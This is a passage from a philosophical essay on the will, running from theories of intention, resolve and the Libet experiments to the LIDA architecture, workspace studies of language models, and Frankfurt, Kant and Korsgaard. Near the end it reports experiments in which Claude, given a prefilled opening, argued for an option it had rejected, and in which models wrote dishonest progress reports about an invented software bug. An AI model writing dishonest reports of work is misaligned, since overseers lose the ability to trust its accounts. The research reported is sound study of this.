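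Singh also showed that, under the earlier theory, an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it would have to believe that it had not just done it. Creel and colleagues answer by tying each act to an outcome, so that a lumberjack's second stroke aims at a deeper cut. Singh's last objection was that agents had to know in advance how the steps of their different plans would fit together. The revised theory requires a complete plan only when an agent intends to act now.

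An agent that can drop a goal only once it is achieved or impossible is more stubborn than a sensible human planner, so Cohen and Levesque also allow goals that depend on background reasons and lapse when those reasons no longer hold. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and desire, and model different types of agent by varying how long these states persist. Cohen and Levesque's logic, unlike Olson's, lets an agent expect side effects without intending them, although Creel and colleagues admit that it does so "for the wrong reasons".

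These definitions show that engineers can specify this part of the will for a machine. Whether language models have states that play this role is an empirical question. An agent that met them could keep to a decision, but the decision might be to commit fraud, and someone else might have supplied the goal.

### Resolutions and temptation

Human intentions are less dependable than the formal ones. Gollwitzer (1999), in *Implementation Intentions*, reports that intentions account for only 20 to 30 per cent of the variance in behaviour. But Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, found that people completed difficult projects about three times as often when they had also decided in what situation they would act. People who make such plans may simply be more motivated, so in a second study the researchers gave all participants the same difficult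 goal and told half of them to make such a plan, and that half again did better.

Philosophers have usually defined weakness of will as acting against one's better judgment. Richard Holton argued that this is a different failing, which he calls *akrasia*, and that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. A resolution, for Holton, is an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Suppose a man resolves to stop drinking, but at a party he persuades himself that one glass would do him good. He drinks in line with his judgment at that moment, so he isn't akratic, but he is weak-willed because he gives in to the desire his resolution was meant to withstand. A woman who thinks she ought to give up meat but has never resolved to do so is akratic when she eats it, but not weak-willed.

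Holton's account explains why people who reason well still fail, since temptation can change their judgment before they act. It also implies that strength of will is not always good. A burglar who loses his nerve is weak-willed by this standard, though he acts better than one who carries on. Haas (2014), in *Weakness of Will*, rejects Holton's distinction and attributes acting against one's better judgment to poor coordination between three decision-making systems. One works from goals, one from habit, and one from built-in responses such as approaching rewards. Haas also thinks the phrase "weakness of will" is misleading, because it suggests "that such a thing as 'the will' even exists".

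The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained why temptation grows as it gets closer. In his account, people and animals value a delayed reward according to a hyperbolic curve:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the reward's present value, A its size, D the delay, and k how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards. Suppose k is 1 per day, and the person can have either 60 units on day 10 or 100 units on day 13.

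| Day | Value of 60 units on day 10 | Value of 100 units on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/11 = 5.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| 6.5 | 60/4.5 = 13.3 | 100/7.5 = 13.3 |
| 9 | 60/2 = 30 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 10 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/4 = 25 |

At first she prefers the larger reward. To find when this changes, let t be the number of days left until the smaller one. The values are equal when 60/(1 + t) = 100/(4 + t), which gives t = 3.5. Once fewer than 3.5 days remain, she prefers the smaller reward, although neither reward has changed and she has learned nothing new. If each day's delay cut a reward's value by the same percentage, the ratio between the two values would stay constant and her preference would never reverse. A designer could build an artificial agent that discounts in this way, so it need not share this human weakness.

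Ainslie described self-control as bargaining between a person's present and future motives. She can't bind her later selves, but she can treat today's choice as a sign of how she will choose in future. Suppose she faces the same choice every ten days. On day 8, the smaller reward is worth 20 to her and the larger one 16.7, so she is about to give in. If she thinks this choice will also decide the next three, she compares four small rewards, worth 29.0 in total, with four large ones, worth 29.5, and she holds out. This would come too late on day 10, when she can have the smaller reward at once. With these numbers, she would have to add about ten thousand further choices to outweigh it.

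On Ainslie's account, a person's resolve consists in what she stands to lose by breaking her own rule, and the will is not a separate faculty. Bratman objected that today's choice is evidence about later choices but doesn't cause them, so it is unclear why she should refuse a drink now just to get evidence that she will refuse later ones. Ainslie can answer that a lapse does affect later choices, by weakening her confidence and with it her motive to abstain. On Holton's account, a resolute person treats the question of whether to hold out as closed and does not keep recalculating, which seems closer to how people resist a drink that is already in front of them.

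### When the brain begins to act

In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show that conscious intentions come too late to start an action. Five participants flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active in spontaneous movements, but the urge participants reported came only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts such acts unconsciously, and that consciousness can at most veto them.

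Participants in Libet's experiment may have reported their urges inaccurately, because it is hard to time an urge by watching a clock. Libet also measured only what set off each movement. The intention that matters most in Bratman's theory came earlier, when the participants consciously agreed to flex a wrist at some point, and that decision settled what they would do.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the build-up. Brain activity fluctuates all the time, and in their model, a person with no reason to move at one moment rather than another starts to move when a chance fluctuation crosses a threshold. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them, so they look only at fluctuations that reached the threshold. The average therefore rises smoothly even if the person had not yet decided anything when the rise began. To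 test the model, Schurger and colleagues interrupted waiting participants with clicks at random times and asked them to respond immediately. The fastest responses tended to follow a similar slow change in activity, as expected under the model. If the model is right, the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, close to the time at which people report the urge to move. But reproducing the signal with a model doesn't show that the early build-up involves no preparation.

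Uri Maoz and colleagues tested in 2019 whether the readiness potential appears before decisions that matter. They analysed data from 18 participants, who chose between pairs of charities by pressing a key with the left or right hand. In the deliberate condition, the chosen charity could receive a real donation of $1,000 and the other nothing. In the arbitrary condition, each would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but was largely absent before deliberate ones. A later signal, which reflects preparation of one hand rather than the other, did not differ reliably between the conditions, so participants seem to have prepared their movements in both. Maoz and colleagues concluded that random fluctuations drive arbitrary choices but not deliberate ones.

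The sample was small, and other brain activity during deliberation might have hidden the signal. The participants were also answering a question on a screen, whereas Libet's chose when to move. Later work raised doubts about the noise explanation. In 2021 Eoin Travers and Patrick Haggard studied people accepting or rejecting gambles and found that a similar signal was no larger when the evidence was weak than when it was strong. It was larger when people had to guess without evidence than when the evidence conflicted. They interpreted the signal as reflecting how far an action comes from within the person, not how uncertain the decision is.

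Choosing which charity gets $1,000 resembles deciding to rescue a child much more than flexing a wrist does, so Maoz and colleagues' result makes it unsafe to generalise from Libet's experiment to moral decisions. But they did not measure when participants became aware of their decisions, so they did not show that conscious thought causes deliberate choices.

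## A computational model of volition

In 2010, Wallach and colleagues adapted LIDA, Stan Franklin's model of cognition, to moral problems. LIDA grew out of IDA, a working program that found new postings for United States sailors at the end of a tour of duty. Wallach and colleagues tried to build decision-making from processes that do not themselves decide. They argue that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for every other decision, so LIDA has no separate component for willing. If the model works, it supports the view that the will is an organisation of simpler processes.

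### One cognitive cycle

LIDA implements global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously. These processes compete for a workspace that holds very little, and whatever wins becomes available to all the others. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates the competition with an experiment in which viewers counted the passes made by one of two basketball teams, and many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. According to the theory, the passes won the competition, so the gorilla never entered the workspace.

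An agent built on LIDA goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. It perceives. It turns sensory input into objects, categories and relations, recalls memories connected with them, and assembles a model of its present situation.
2. Parts of that model compete for attention. Small programs called attention codelets each look for one kind of thing and gather what they find into coalitions. The strongest coalition wins.
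3. The agent broadcasts the winning content to all its other processes. Franklin calls this content conscious in a functional sense, which leaves open whether the agent experiences anything.
4. It selects an action. The broadcast activates stored templates, each of which links a context to an action and an expected result. The agent picks one and carries it out.

At the pond, "a child is drowning" would have to beat "these shoes are new" at the second step before it could influence the fourth. Wallach and colleagues estimate that a human cycle takes about 300 milliseconds and that cycles overlap, so a person completes five to ten a second. They cite evidence from neuroscience for such cycles but say none of it is conclusive.

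Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation, which puts the model on Hume's side of the dispute about reason and passion. Each feeling has a valence, meaning it is positive or negative to some degree. For example, distress at holding one's breath too long is negative, and relief at the next breath is positive. A feeling first strengthens the coalition it belongs to, which helps that coalition win attention. If the feeling then forms part of the broadcast, it also strengthens any action template whose context includes it. It can also change how the agent performs the action, as when an angry person squeezes a can of soda too hard. A number standing for a feeling, with no bodily sensation behind it, may not have the feeling's full effect on a choice.

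They call the selected action the agent's current intention and its expected result the current goal. This notion of intention demands much less than Bratman's, in which an intention to fly home on Sunday has to last through hundreds of thousands of cycles a day.

### Proposers, objectors and a timer

Most actions in LIDA involve no volition. Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with a drive to the airport. Planning the route in advance is volitional. To turn left at the correct junction, the driver has to read the street sign consciously, but usually makes the choice to turn unconsciously. Small steering corrections are automatic, and if another car cuts in, an alarm mechanism triggers braking before the driver has time to think. Wallach and colleagues suppose that most moral behaviour is equally quick. An agent starts to deliberate when a situation seems new, because none of its habits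 fits.

The paper's account of deliberation draws on William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James argued that the idea of an action tends to produce the action by itself unless a conflicting idea blocks it. His example is getting out of bed on a cold morning. People lie there struggling with themselves and then find that they have got up, because for a moment no thought of the cold opposed the thought of rising.

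Wallach and colleagues restate the theory in terms of proposers, objectors and supporters. For example, a proposer suggests orange juice to a thirsty man, and an objector says that it is too sweet. Another proposer suggests beer, and another objector says that it is too early in the day. A supporter then adds that orange juice is more nutritious, no further objection arises, and the man drinks the juice. In LIDA, each proposer, objector and supporter is an attention codelet that tries to bring one idea into the workspace.

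James's theory does not specify how long an idea must go unopposed, so LIDA includes a timer. The timer starts when a proposal comes to mind. An objection stops and resets it, and a supporting idea or a new proposal starts it again. If the timer runs out, the agent acts on the proposal unless there is an emergency.

Two devices keep the argument from repeating forever. Each codelet loses strength every time it brings its idea to mind, and the timer runs for a little less time after each restart, a feature called impatience. The plans also included a third device, a monitoring process that would detect when the deliberation had gone on long enough and pick an option.

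This design gives an unusual answer to the problem of the being at the pond. To get from its verdict to the water, the being needs only a process that turns the verdict into a proposal, with no extra push. Acting is the default and deliberation works by delaying it, so once "wade in" has come to mind, the being will go in unless objections keep arriving.

However, James thought this was enough only in easy cases. In hard cases, he thought a person has to make an effort of attention to keep a difficult idea in mind, and he considered that effort the essential part of willing. LIDA includes a competition for attention, but nothing in it clearly corresponds to an effort to influence the result.

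### Copying office software at home

The moral example is about an employee whose company has bought a licence for Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program. She has learned to use it at work and feels an urge to copy it onto her own computer. In an inner dialogue, she tells herself that she shouldn't, because that would be illegal and stealing. She replies that she would use it for projects that benefit the company, which owns the software. She then admits that she would also use it for her own projects, but answers that most of the work would be for the company.

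When the proposal "let's copy Photoshop" reaches the workspace, the agent adds it to its model of the situation. The agent's memory already links copying with stealing, so the proposal retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector codelet then forms a coalition with the content "don't copy Photoshop; that would be stealing". If this coalition wins the next competition, it stops the timer. The rule can influence the decision only in this way, though a supporter can also call on a rule.

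The agent's moral objection depends heavily on the link between copying and stealing. Whether copying a program mainly for one's employer's benefit counts as stealing is a matter for judgment, but in this model an association settles it. An agent without that association would not object to the copying, and an agent that associated borrowing with stealing would have qualms about borrowing books from a library.

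Repeated deliberation can turn into habit. If the agent applies the rule to software often enough, it may form a new concept, "don't copy software without a licence", and connect it with unpleasant feelings. That concept then inhibits the proposers, so the idea of copying no longer comes to mind and the agent behaves much like Holton's resolute person. Some licences, however, allow a second copy at home. After deliberating about such a case once and making the copy, the agent can learn to copy in that context without further thought.

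### A run with numbers

Wallach and colleagues describe this process without numbers. The example below is our own, and it simplifies the model by having the proposal and the objection strictly alternate. Each loses 0.2 in strength whenever it comes to mind, and needs a strength of at least 0.4 to come to mind again. The objection, "that would be stealing", starts at 0.9. The proposal to copy Photoshop starts at 0.8 in one version and 1.0 in the other. The table gives the strengths after each turn, with the proposal first.

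| Turn | Comes to mind | Proposal starts at 0.8 | Proposal starts at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| 1 | Proposal | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| 2 | Objection | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| 3 | Proposal | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 |
| 4 | Objection | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| 5 | Proposal | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| 6 | Objection | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| 7 | Proposal | Too weak to return: the idea dies out | 0.2, 0.3 |
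| 8 | Objection | – | Too weak to return: the timer runs out and the agent copies the program |

An idea that starts with strength s, where s is at least 0.4, can come to mind n times:

n = ⌊(s − 0.4)/0.2⌋ + 1

The brackets mean "round down to a whole number", so strengths of 0.8 and 0.9 both give three times, and 1.0 gives four. The agent acts if the proposal can come to mind more often than the objection.

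The licence, the employer's interests and the rule about theft were the same in both versions. The only difference was that the employee wanted the program a little more in the second. The result would also be the same if the objection were "the installation disc is in another room", as long as that objection started at 0.9 too.

The timer also introduces a bias. Time pressure always favours the proposal in this design, because the agent acts when the timer runs out. Suppose that by turn 5 the timer has become so short that it runs out before the objection can return. The agent then copies the program even in the first version, although the objection now stands at 0.5 and the proposal at only 0.2. This bias is desirable if the proposal is to rescue a child, but not if it is to steal.

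### Whether strength can stand in for merit

In 2011 Wallach and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, admitting that such a process could be a mere "battle of urges". They replied that it counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. "That would be stealing" expresses a reason, so by this standard the employee deliberates in both versions of the run.

This standard is too weak. Two people in a shouting match may both have good reasons, but if the louder one gets his way because he is louder, the reasons did not determine the outcome. A process is deliberation only if the strength of each element also depends on how good a reason it is.

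Wallach and colleagues can answer that it would in a well-trained agent. Strength in LIDA reflects past learning, and they suggest that constraints such as not killing could become very strong through links to shame or fear. A person brought up to hate stealing might have an objection that starts at 2.0, which no ordinary wish for software could outlast. This reply is good but incomplete. Human moral education works partly by attaching feelings to rules, and we don't think a decent person's revulsion at murder makes her refusal to kill any less her own.

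But strength learned in this way can be wrong, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that negative feelings may attach to outsiders automatically and produce prejudice. LIDA corrects such mistakes by comparing results with expectations. When the agent acts, it creates another codelet that looks for any difference between what happened and what it predicted, and the difference strengthens or weakens the tendency to do the same again. If a theft succeeds as the agent predicted, the codelet finds no difference to correct. The agent can learn a moral lesson from the comparison only if it already expects its act to turn out well morally and can recognise that it hasn't. Wallach and colleagues limit their claim about moral development to agents that have such expectations.

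The monitoring process might do better. An agent that could examine its own rules might notice that its objection to copying rests on a crude association, or that its objection to some group of people has no basis. In 2010, however, the monitor that was to end long deliberations had not been implemented, and reflection on moral rules was described as far beyond anything LIDA could do. It is also unclear how the monitor would choose. If the strongest consideration won there too, the same problem would arise one level up. If the monitor could recognise the better reason, it would be doing what Kant calls practical reason, and an explanation of how simpler processes produce a will would first have to explain the monitor.

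The authors call LIDA "morally neutral" because an agent built on it may act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. They also ask whether proposers and objectors are too simple to capture human moral conflict. Their model explains how an agent can stop deliberating and act, which the maxim-checking programs did not attempt, but not how the better reason prevails.

### LIDA's successors

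Work on LIDA continued for at least another decade. *From Smart Sensing to Consciousness* (2022) cites a 2021 article by Kugele and Franklin on learning in LIDA. *A conceptual framework of Intelligent Management Control System for Higher Education* (2022), which plans software for universities, praises LIDA's ability to handle both symbols and numbers but criticizes its complexity and heavy use of computing resources. The paper proposes adding a machine-learning module.

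More recent designs put language models inside a workspace. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) lists several, including CogniPair (2025), which simulates speed dating and hiring. *Cognibit* (2026) describes an agent whose modules bid for control every tenth of a second. The emotion module, for example, bids 0.2 plus 0.8 times the intensity of the emotion. The highest bid wins if it exceeds 0.7, so strength determines the winner, as it does in LIDA.

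Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, proposes a different design called Global Workspace Agents. One language model generates several candidate thoughts. A second gives each a score from −5 to +5 and a short criticism. A third reads the candidates and criticisms, picks a winner and decides whether to respond or think further. It need not pick the highest score, so a good criticism can lead it to reject a candidate that scored well. The system also receives a fixed description of its character at the start of every cycle, including the statement that it is "honest rather than agreeable". Shang publishes the prompts and the algorithm but no experiments.

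Unlike LIDA, Shang's design can select by content, because it gives the choice to a language model that can already weigh reasons and instructs it to select whatever "feels most true, complete, and worth expressing". That model is itself a decider, whereas LIDA builds decisions out of simpler parts and takes no account of the merit of the reasons. Shang's approach may be better for engineering, but it does not answer Wallach's question about how a will arises from other processes.

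In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) reviewed ten older architectures and several dozen recent systems and found most of LIDA's elements in use somewhere. Some systems have a small workspace with competition and broadcast, and others learn which members of a team to consult. No system they reviewed both used the broadcast cycle and learned from outcomes which contents should enter the workspace. LIDA's designers had not built this kind of learning either. In 2010 they said they were considering how attention could be learned but had not yet designed a way to do it.

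### What it would mean for a will to emerge

When people say that a will could emerge from other processes, they may mean that the parts together have a capacity that none of them has alone. Decision-making emerges in LIDA in this sense, since no single codelet can make a decision, but only because Franklin's team designed the proposers, the objectors and the timer to produce it. People may also mean that a capacity develops through learning, without anyone building it in. LIDA might acquire particular habits and rules this way, but not its procedure for making decisions.

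There is now good evidence that something like a workspace can emerge without being designed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal patterns that dispose the model to use a particular word, now or later, and called the set of these patterns the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, point out that neither the model's architecture nor its training explicitly required such a structure.

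The evidence comes from interventions described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model was answering questions about France. Its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so several processes were using the same pattern. When the researchers deleted the most active contents of the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. This fits an emergent capacity, which should disappear when the organisation it depends on is disrupted, while simpler abilities remain.

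A system can have a workspace and make little use of what it broadcasts. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tests for this in small language models. In one model, one module tracks who is holding each object and another tracks where each person is. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital, so the model answers that the football is in the room. He and Wu then replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the message, the model will still answer "room". If the message already contains the answer and the second module only passes it on, the model will answer "kitchen". If the second module combines the message with its own information about where Bill is, the model will answer "hospital", as it did in 97 per cent of cases.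 Another model also had a workspace but made almost no use of what the workspace broadcast.

A similar test could show whether an agent decides by the strength of its motives or the merit of its reasons. Suppose an agent strongly objects to copying Photoshop, and a researcher tells it that the licence allows a copy at home. If the agent decides by reasons, the objection should lose its force at once, however often past experience has reinforced it. The researcher could then leave the licence as it was and increase only the agent's desire for the program. The decision should stay the same, but in our run the increased desire reversed it.

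Nobody has run this test on the J-space, but some of the experiments there bear on whether an internal objection can stop an action. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it selected the option Claude had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. In LIDA, an objection that reached the workspace would have stopped the timer, but Claude went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases. When the researchers made it begin with a factual error or misstate somebody else's preference, it corrected itself or stopped almost every time. Claude was therefore able to break off, but its own preference was usually not enough to make it do so. Perhaps it treated the opening words as a decision already made, though this would be a weak form of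 commitment because the researchers had made the decision.

In another experiment, the model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The researchers asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the pattern for France from the early layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it name France by mistake about five times as often when asked for a different country. In this case, a represented idea did help to hold back a response, which is the function of an objector in LIDA.

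Dehaene and Naccache also list what the model lacks. It mostly reacts to input, although the text it generates gives it a kind of loop. It has no body that could feel pleasure or pain, and a conversation leaves no lasting trace in its connections. This last gap matters more for a will than for a workspace, because keeping to a decision requires a way to carry it forward. An external store of notes and plans might provide one, and researchers would then have to test that store as part of the model's organisation.

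The clearest case of a moral idea affecting conduct comes from a training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it in the middle of tasks and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. Later they gave it records of work in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without inviting any reflection. Its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest", the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal made no difference to the untrained model. Much of the improvement therefore depended on these ideas. But the principles came from a document that Anthropic had written, and training on worse principles would presumably have instilled those instead.

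## Endorsing one's motives and giving oneself a law

In LIDA, the strongest consideration wins, whether or not it is a good one. People sometimes act the same way. An addict may swear off a drug in the morning and take it at night. He wants it, he knows what he is doing and nobody forces him, yet he may say that the craving took over, as though it were not part of him. An account of what he means would explain why some motives belong to a person's own will and others do not, and what a machine needs besides a way of choosing between its goals.

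### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt offered such an account in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Animals and people both have first-order desires, which are desires to do things. People also have what Frankfurt calls second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. A second-order desire becomes a second-order volition when the person wants a particular desire to move him to act, as when a distracted man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone, so a second-order volition is a desire about what one's will should be.

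He illustrates this with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. All of them take the drug.

| Addict | Which desire he wants to be moved by | How he stands to the craving |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to refrain | He disowns it, and it moves him against his will |
| Wanton | He has no preference | He neither owns nor disowns it |
| Willing | The craving | He has made it his own |

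Frankfurt's wanton addict may be very good at working out how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his desire for it to move him. Frankfurt concludes that the essence of being a person lies "not in reason but in will", though he adds that only a rational being could form second-order volitions. Kant's calculator, which adds up its incentives and pursues the greatest sum, could be a wanton.

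Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug, even though he could not have resisted it, because he also wants the craving to move him. But a second-order volition like this need not be moral or even carefully considered. Frankfurt's account concerns what makes a will a person's own, and a person can fully endorse a vicious desire.

### Whether a higher-order desire has any authority

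Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is only another desire. The unwilling addict has a craving and a wish not to act on it. If he identifies with the wish, something must explain why, because he could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. A desire of any higher order would raise the same question.

Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and answered that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson called this arbitrary, since refusing to go on asking does not answer the question. He added that if commitment can end the regress, a person could commit himself directly to a course of action, and the higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

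In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone could check forever, but she has good reason to stop once she is confident that she would always get the same answer. Similarly, a person who endorses a desire wholeheartedly, without conflict or reservation, has no reason to consult a higher-order desire. Frankfurt eventually described wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in which she has no wish to change how she is. This stops the regress, because the absence of a wish is not another desire. It is less clear that satisfaction gives the endorsed desire any authority, since exhaustion or a sedative can also remove the wish to change.

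Watson's own proposal separates valuing from desiring. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, yet see no value in doing it. A man may feel a strong aversion to divorce because of his upbringing, while judging that he has no reason to stay married. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends they would put forward in a cool and honest moment as part of a good and defensible life. They act freely to the extent that these values determine what they do.

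An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, which Mogensen (2025) discusses in *Once More, Without Feeling*, supports the distinction. A man is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. His disposition explains his behaviour but doesn't make it sensible, even if he wants to keep the disposition. Quinn thought the behaviour would be sensible only if the man saw something good in it. Mogensen thinks either such a judgment or a suitable feeling would be enough.

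An account based on valuing also fits beliefs better than Frankfurt's does. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) points out that it seems unpromising to say a belief is a person's own because she wants to have it. A father may badly want to believe that his son is innocent, but that doesn't make the belief any more his own. If the verdict "I ought to wade in" is a belief, it is more likely to be the being's own because the being grasps the reasons for it than because the being wants to have it.

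But people's values do not always represent them best. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and then finds he can't do it. On Watson's account, Huck's sympathy obstructs his will, yet many readers think it is the best thing about him. Watson later conceded that his account, like Frankfurt's, does not deal with indoctrinated people. The same difficulty arises with machines whose values come from a designer.

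Bratman extended his theory of planning to this problem, suggesting that people govern themselves through policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons. Someone might have a policy of giving her wish for revenge no weight when she decides how to treat a colleague. Unlike a passing desire, such a policy coordinates what she does over months and years, and Bratman thinks this is why it counts as her own point of view. His account explains better than a hierarchy of desires does why one attitude should have a special status. It does not show that the policy is a good one, because a policy of pursuing a feud could also coordinate someone's actions over many years.

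### A law that binds without a condition

Autonomy, for Kant, requires more than endorsing one's motives. In the *Groundwork*, he contrasts two reasons for not lying. One man tells the truth because he wants to keep his good name. His rule binds him only while he cares about his reputation, and only when a lie might damage it. Another man refuses to lie even if it could never bring him any discredit. Kant calls the first man's will heteronomous because his rule comes from something he wants, and it would still be heteronomous if he were wholehearted about wanting it.

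Commands also bind conditionally. A soldier who obeys an order because he fears punishment has no reason to obey once the officer can no longer punish him. If he obeys because he thinks soldiers ought to follow lawful orders, the order binds him through that principle, and we can then ask why the principle binds him. Citing a higher command would raise the same question again. Kant concludes that an unconditional law cannot depend on any interest. Only laws that a will can also regard itself as giving could bind it unconditionally.

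Giving oneself a law means testing one's maxim by one's own practical reason and being bound by the result, not choosing a rule one likes. A shopkeeper who returns an overpayment did not invent honesty, but her own reasoning binds her to it, so her obligation doesn't depend on a reward or threat.

A law that one gives oneself seems too easy to escape. A woman who makes it a rule not to eat after eight can cancel the rule at nine. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Kant raises the same problem in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He answers that a human being can regard herself both as a natural being and as a free one, so the self that binds and the self that is bound are not the same in every respect. He also remarks that a lawgiver may be the author of the obligation to obey a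 law without being the author of the law.

The second remark is more helpful. A mathematician who proves a theorem accepts it on the authority of her own reasoning, but she cannot make it false. If the moral law is like the theorem, people can bind themselves to it without being able to change it. But "legislation" is then a rather misleading word, since legislators normally have some choice about what to enact.

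### Korsgaard's answer

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives the agent a larger part in making the law. Human minds are reflective, so a person can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She needs a reason to decide. Korsgaard thinks reasons come from practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a teacher or somebody's friend. In an example from the Stanford teaching slides *Reflective deliberation*, a teacher who never turns up for her lectures can no longer rationally think of herself as a teacher, though missing one lecture would not have this effect. Korsgaard accepts that such small lapses weaken an obligation when the temptation is great, much as they threaten the bargain in Ainslie's account of self-control.

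A teacher can resign, but her reason for resigning must come from some other way of valuing herself. If she gave up every such identity, she would have no reasons to act. Korsgaard can use this point to answer the puzzle about repeal. People can repeal particular laws they have given themselves, but repealing a law also requires a reason, so they cannot repeal the requirement to act on some principle they endorse. Korsgaard also argues that the need for reasons comes from being human, and that anyone who acts must therefore value her own humanity.

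In later work, Korsgaard says that people constitute themselves as agents by acting on such principles. She borrows a comparison from Plato: a city acts when its citizens decide something according to its constitution, not when some of them riot. Similarly, a craving can move a person's hand, but the movement is fully her action only if it comes from a principle that represents her as a whole.

Lueck, in *Kant's Fact of Reason as Source of Normativity*, compares Kant's starting point, the experience of being bound by the moral law, with Korsgaard's, the fact that our minds are reflective. Korsgaard assumes less, so she has more to prove. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why a reflective self must decide anything rather than simply watch its impulses, and why it must decide by anything resembling a law. Korsgaard can answer the second question by saying that without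 a principle behind a choice, nothing would distinguish the person's choosing from an impulse determining what the person does. The first is harder to answer, because a being might be able to observe its motives but not interfere with them.

The step to morality is also disputed, because a person who must value her own humanity might still not value anyone else's. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat her own humanity as a source of reasons for herself alone. But a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to win without having any reason to help him.

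McDonald thinks that Korsgaard's account also makes it hard to hold people responsible for wrongdoing. If acting on the right principles is what makes someone an agent, a wrongdoer seems to be less of an agent and so less answerable. Reinhold found a similar problem in Kant. McDonald proposes that Kantians adopt Frankfurt's view of responsibility instead. A thief who wants greed to move him would then be fully answerable for the theft.

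### The shmagent

Korsgaard's strategy is a form of constitutivism, which derives the authority of norms from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to the whole strategy. Even if nobody can act without aiming to constitute herself as an agent, a critic might say that he doesn't care about being an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", who closely resembles an agent but lacks that aim. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess. Likewise, the rules of agency would bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and the rules themselves cannot supply that reason.

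Ferrero (2009) argues in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that the comparison between agency and chess fails in two ways. First, taking up chess, playing it and giving it up are all exercises of agency. Second, someone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do. She can leave agency for a while, for example by taking a sleeping pill, but she takes the pill for a reason. A being that was indifferent to reasons could not argue that it had no reason to be an agent.

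The shmagency objection does not depend on finding someone who can consistently defend being a shmagent, which Ferrero shows is impossible. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch argues that norms built into agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. If a woman could not even think about her compulsion to count stairs without counting, she could never escape it, but it would not follow that she ought to count.

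Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had any reason to become parents. But constitutivists still have to show that agency does provide such reasons, and that some of them are moral. Ferrero does not try to derive any particular norms.

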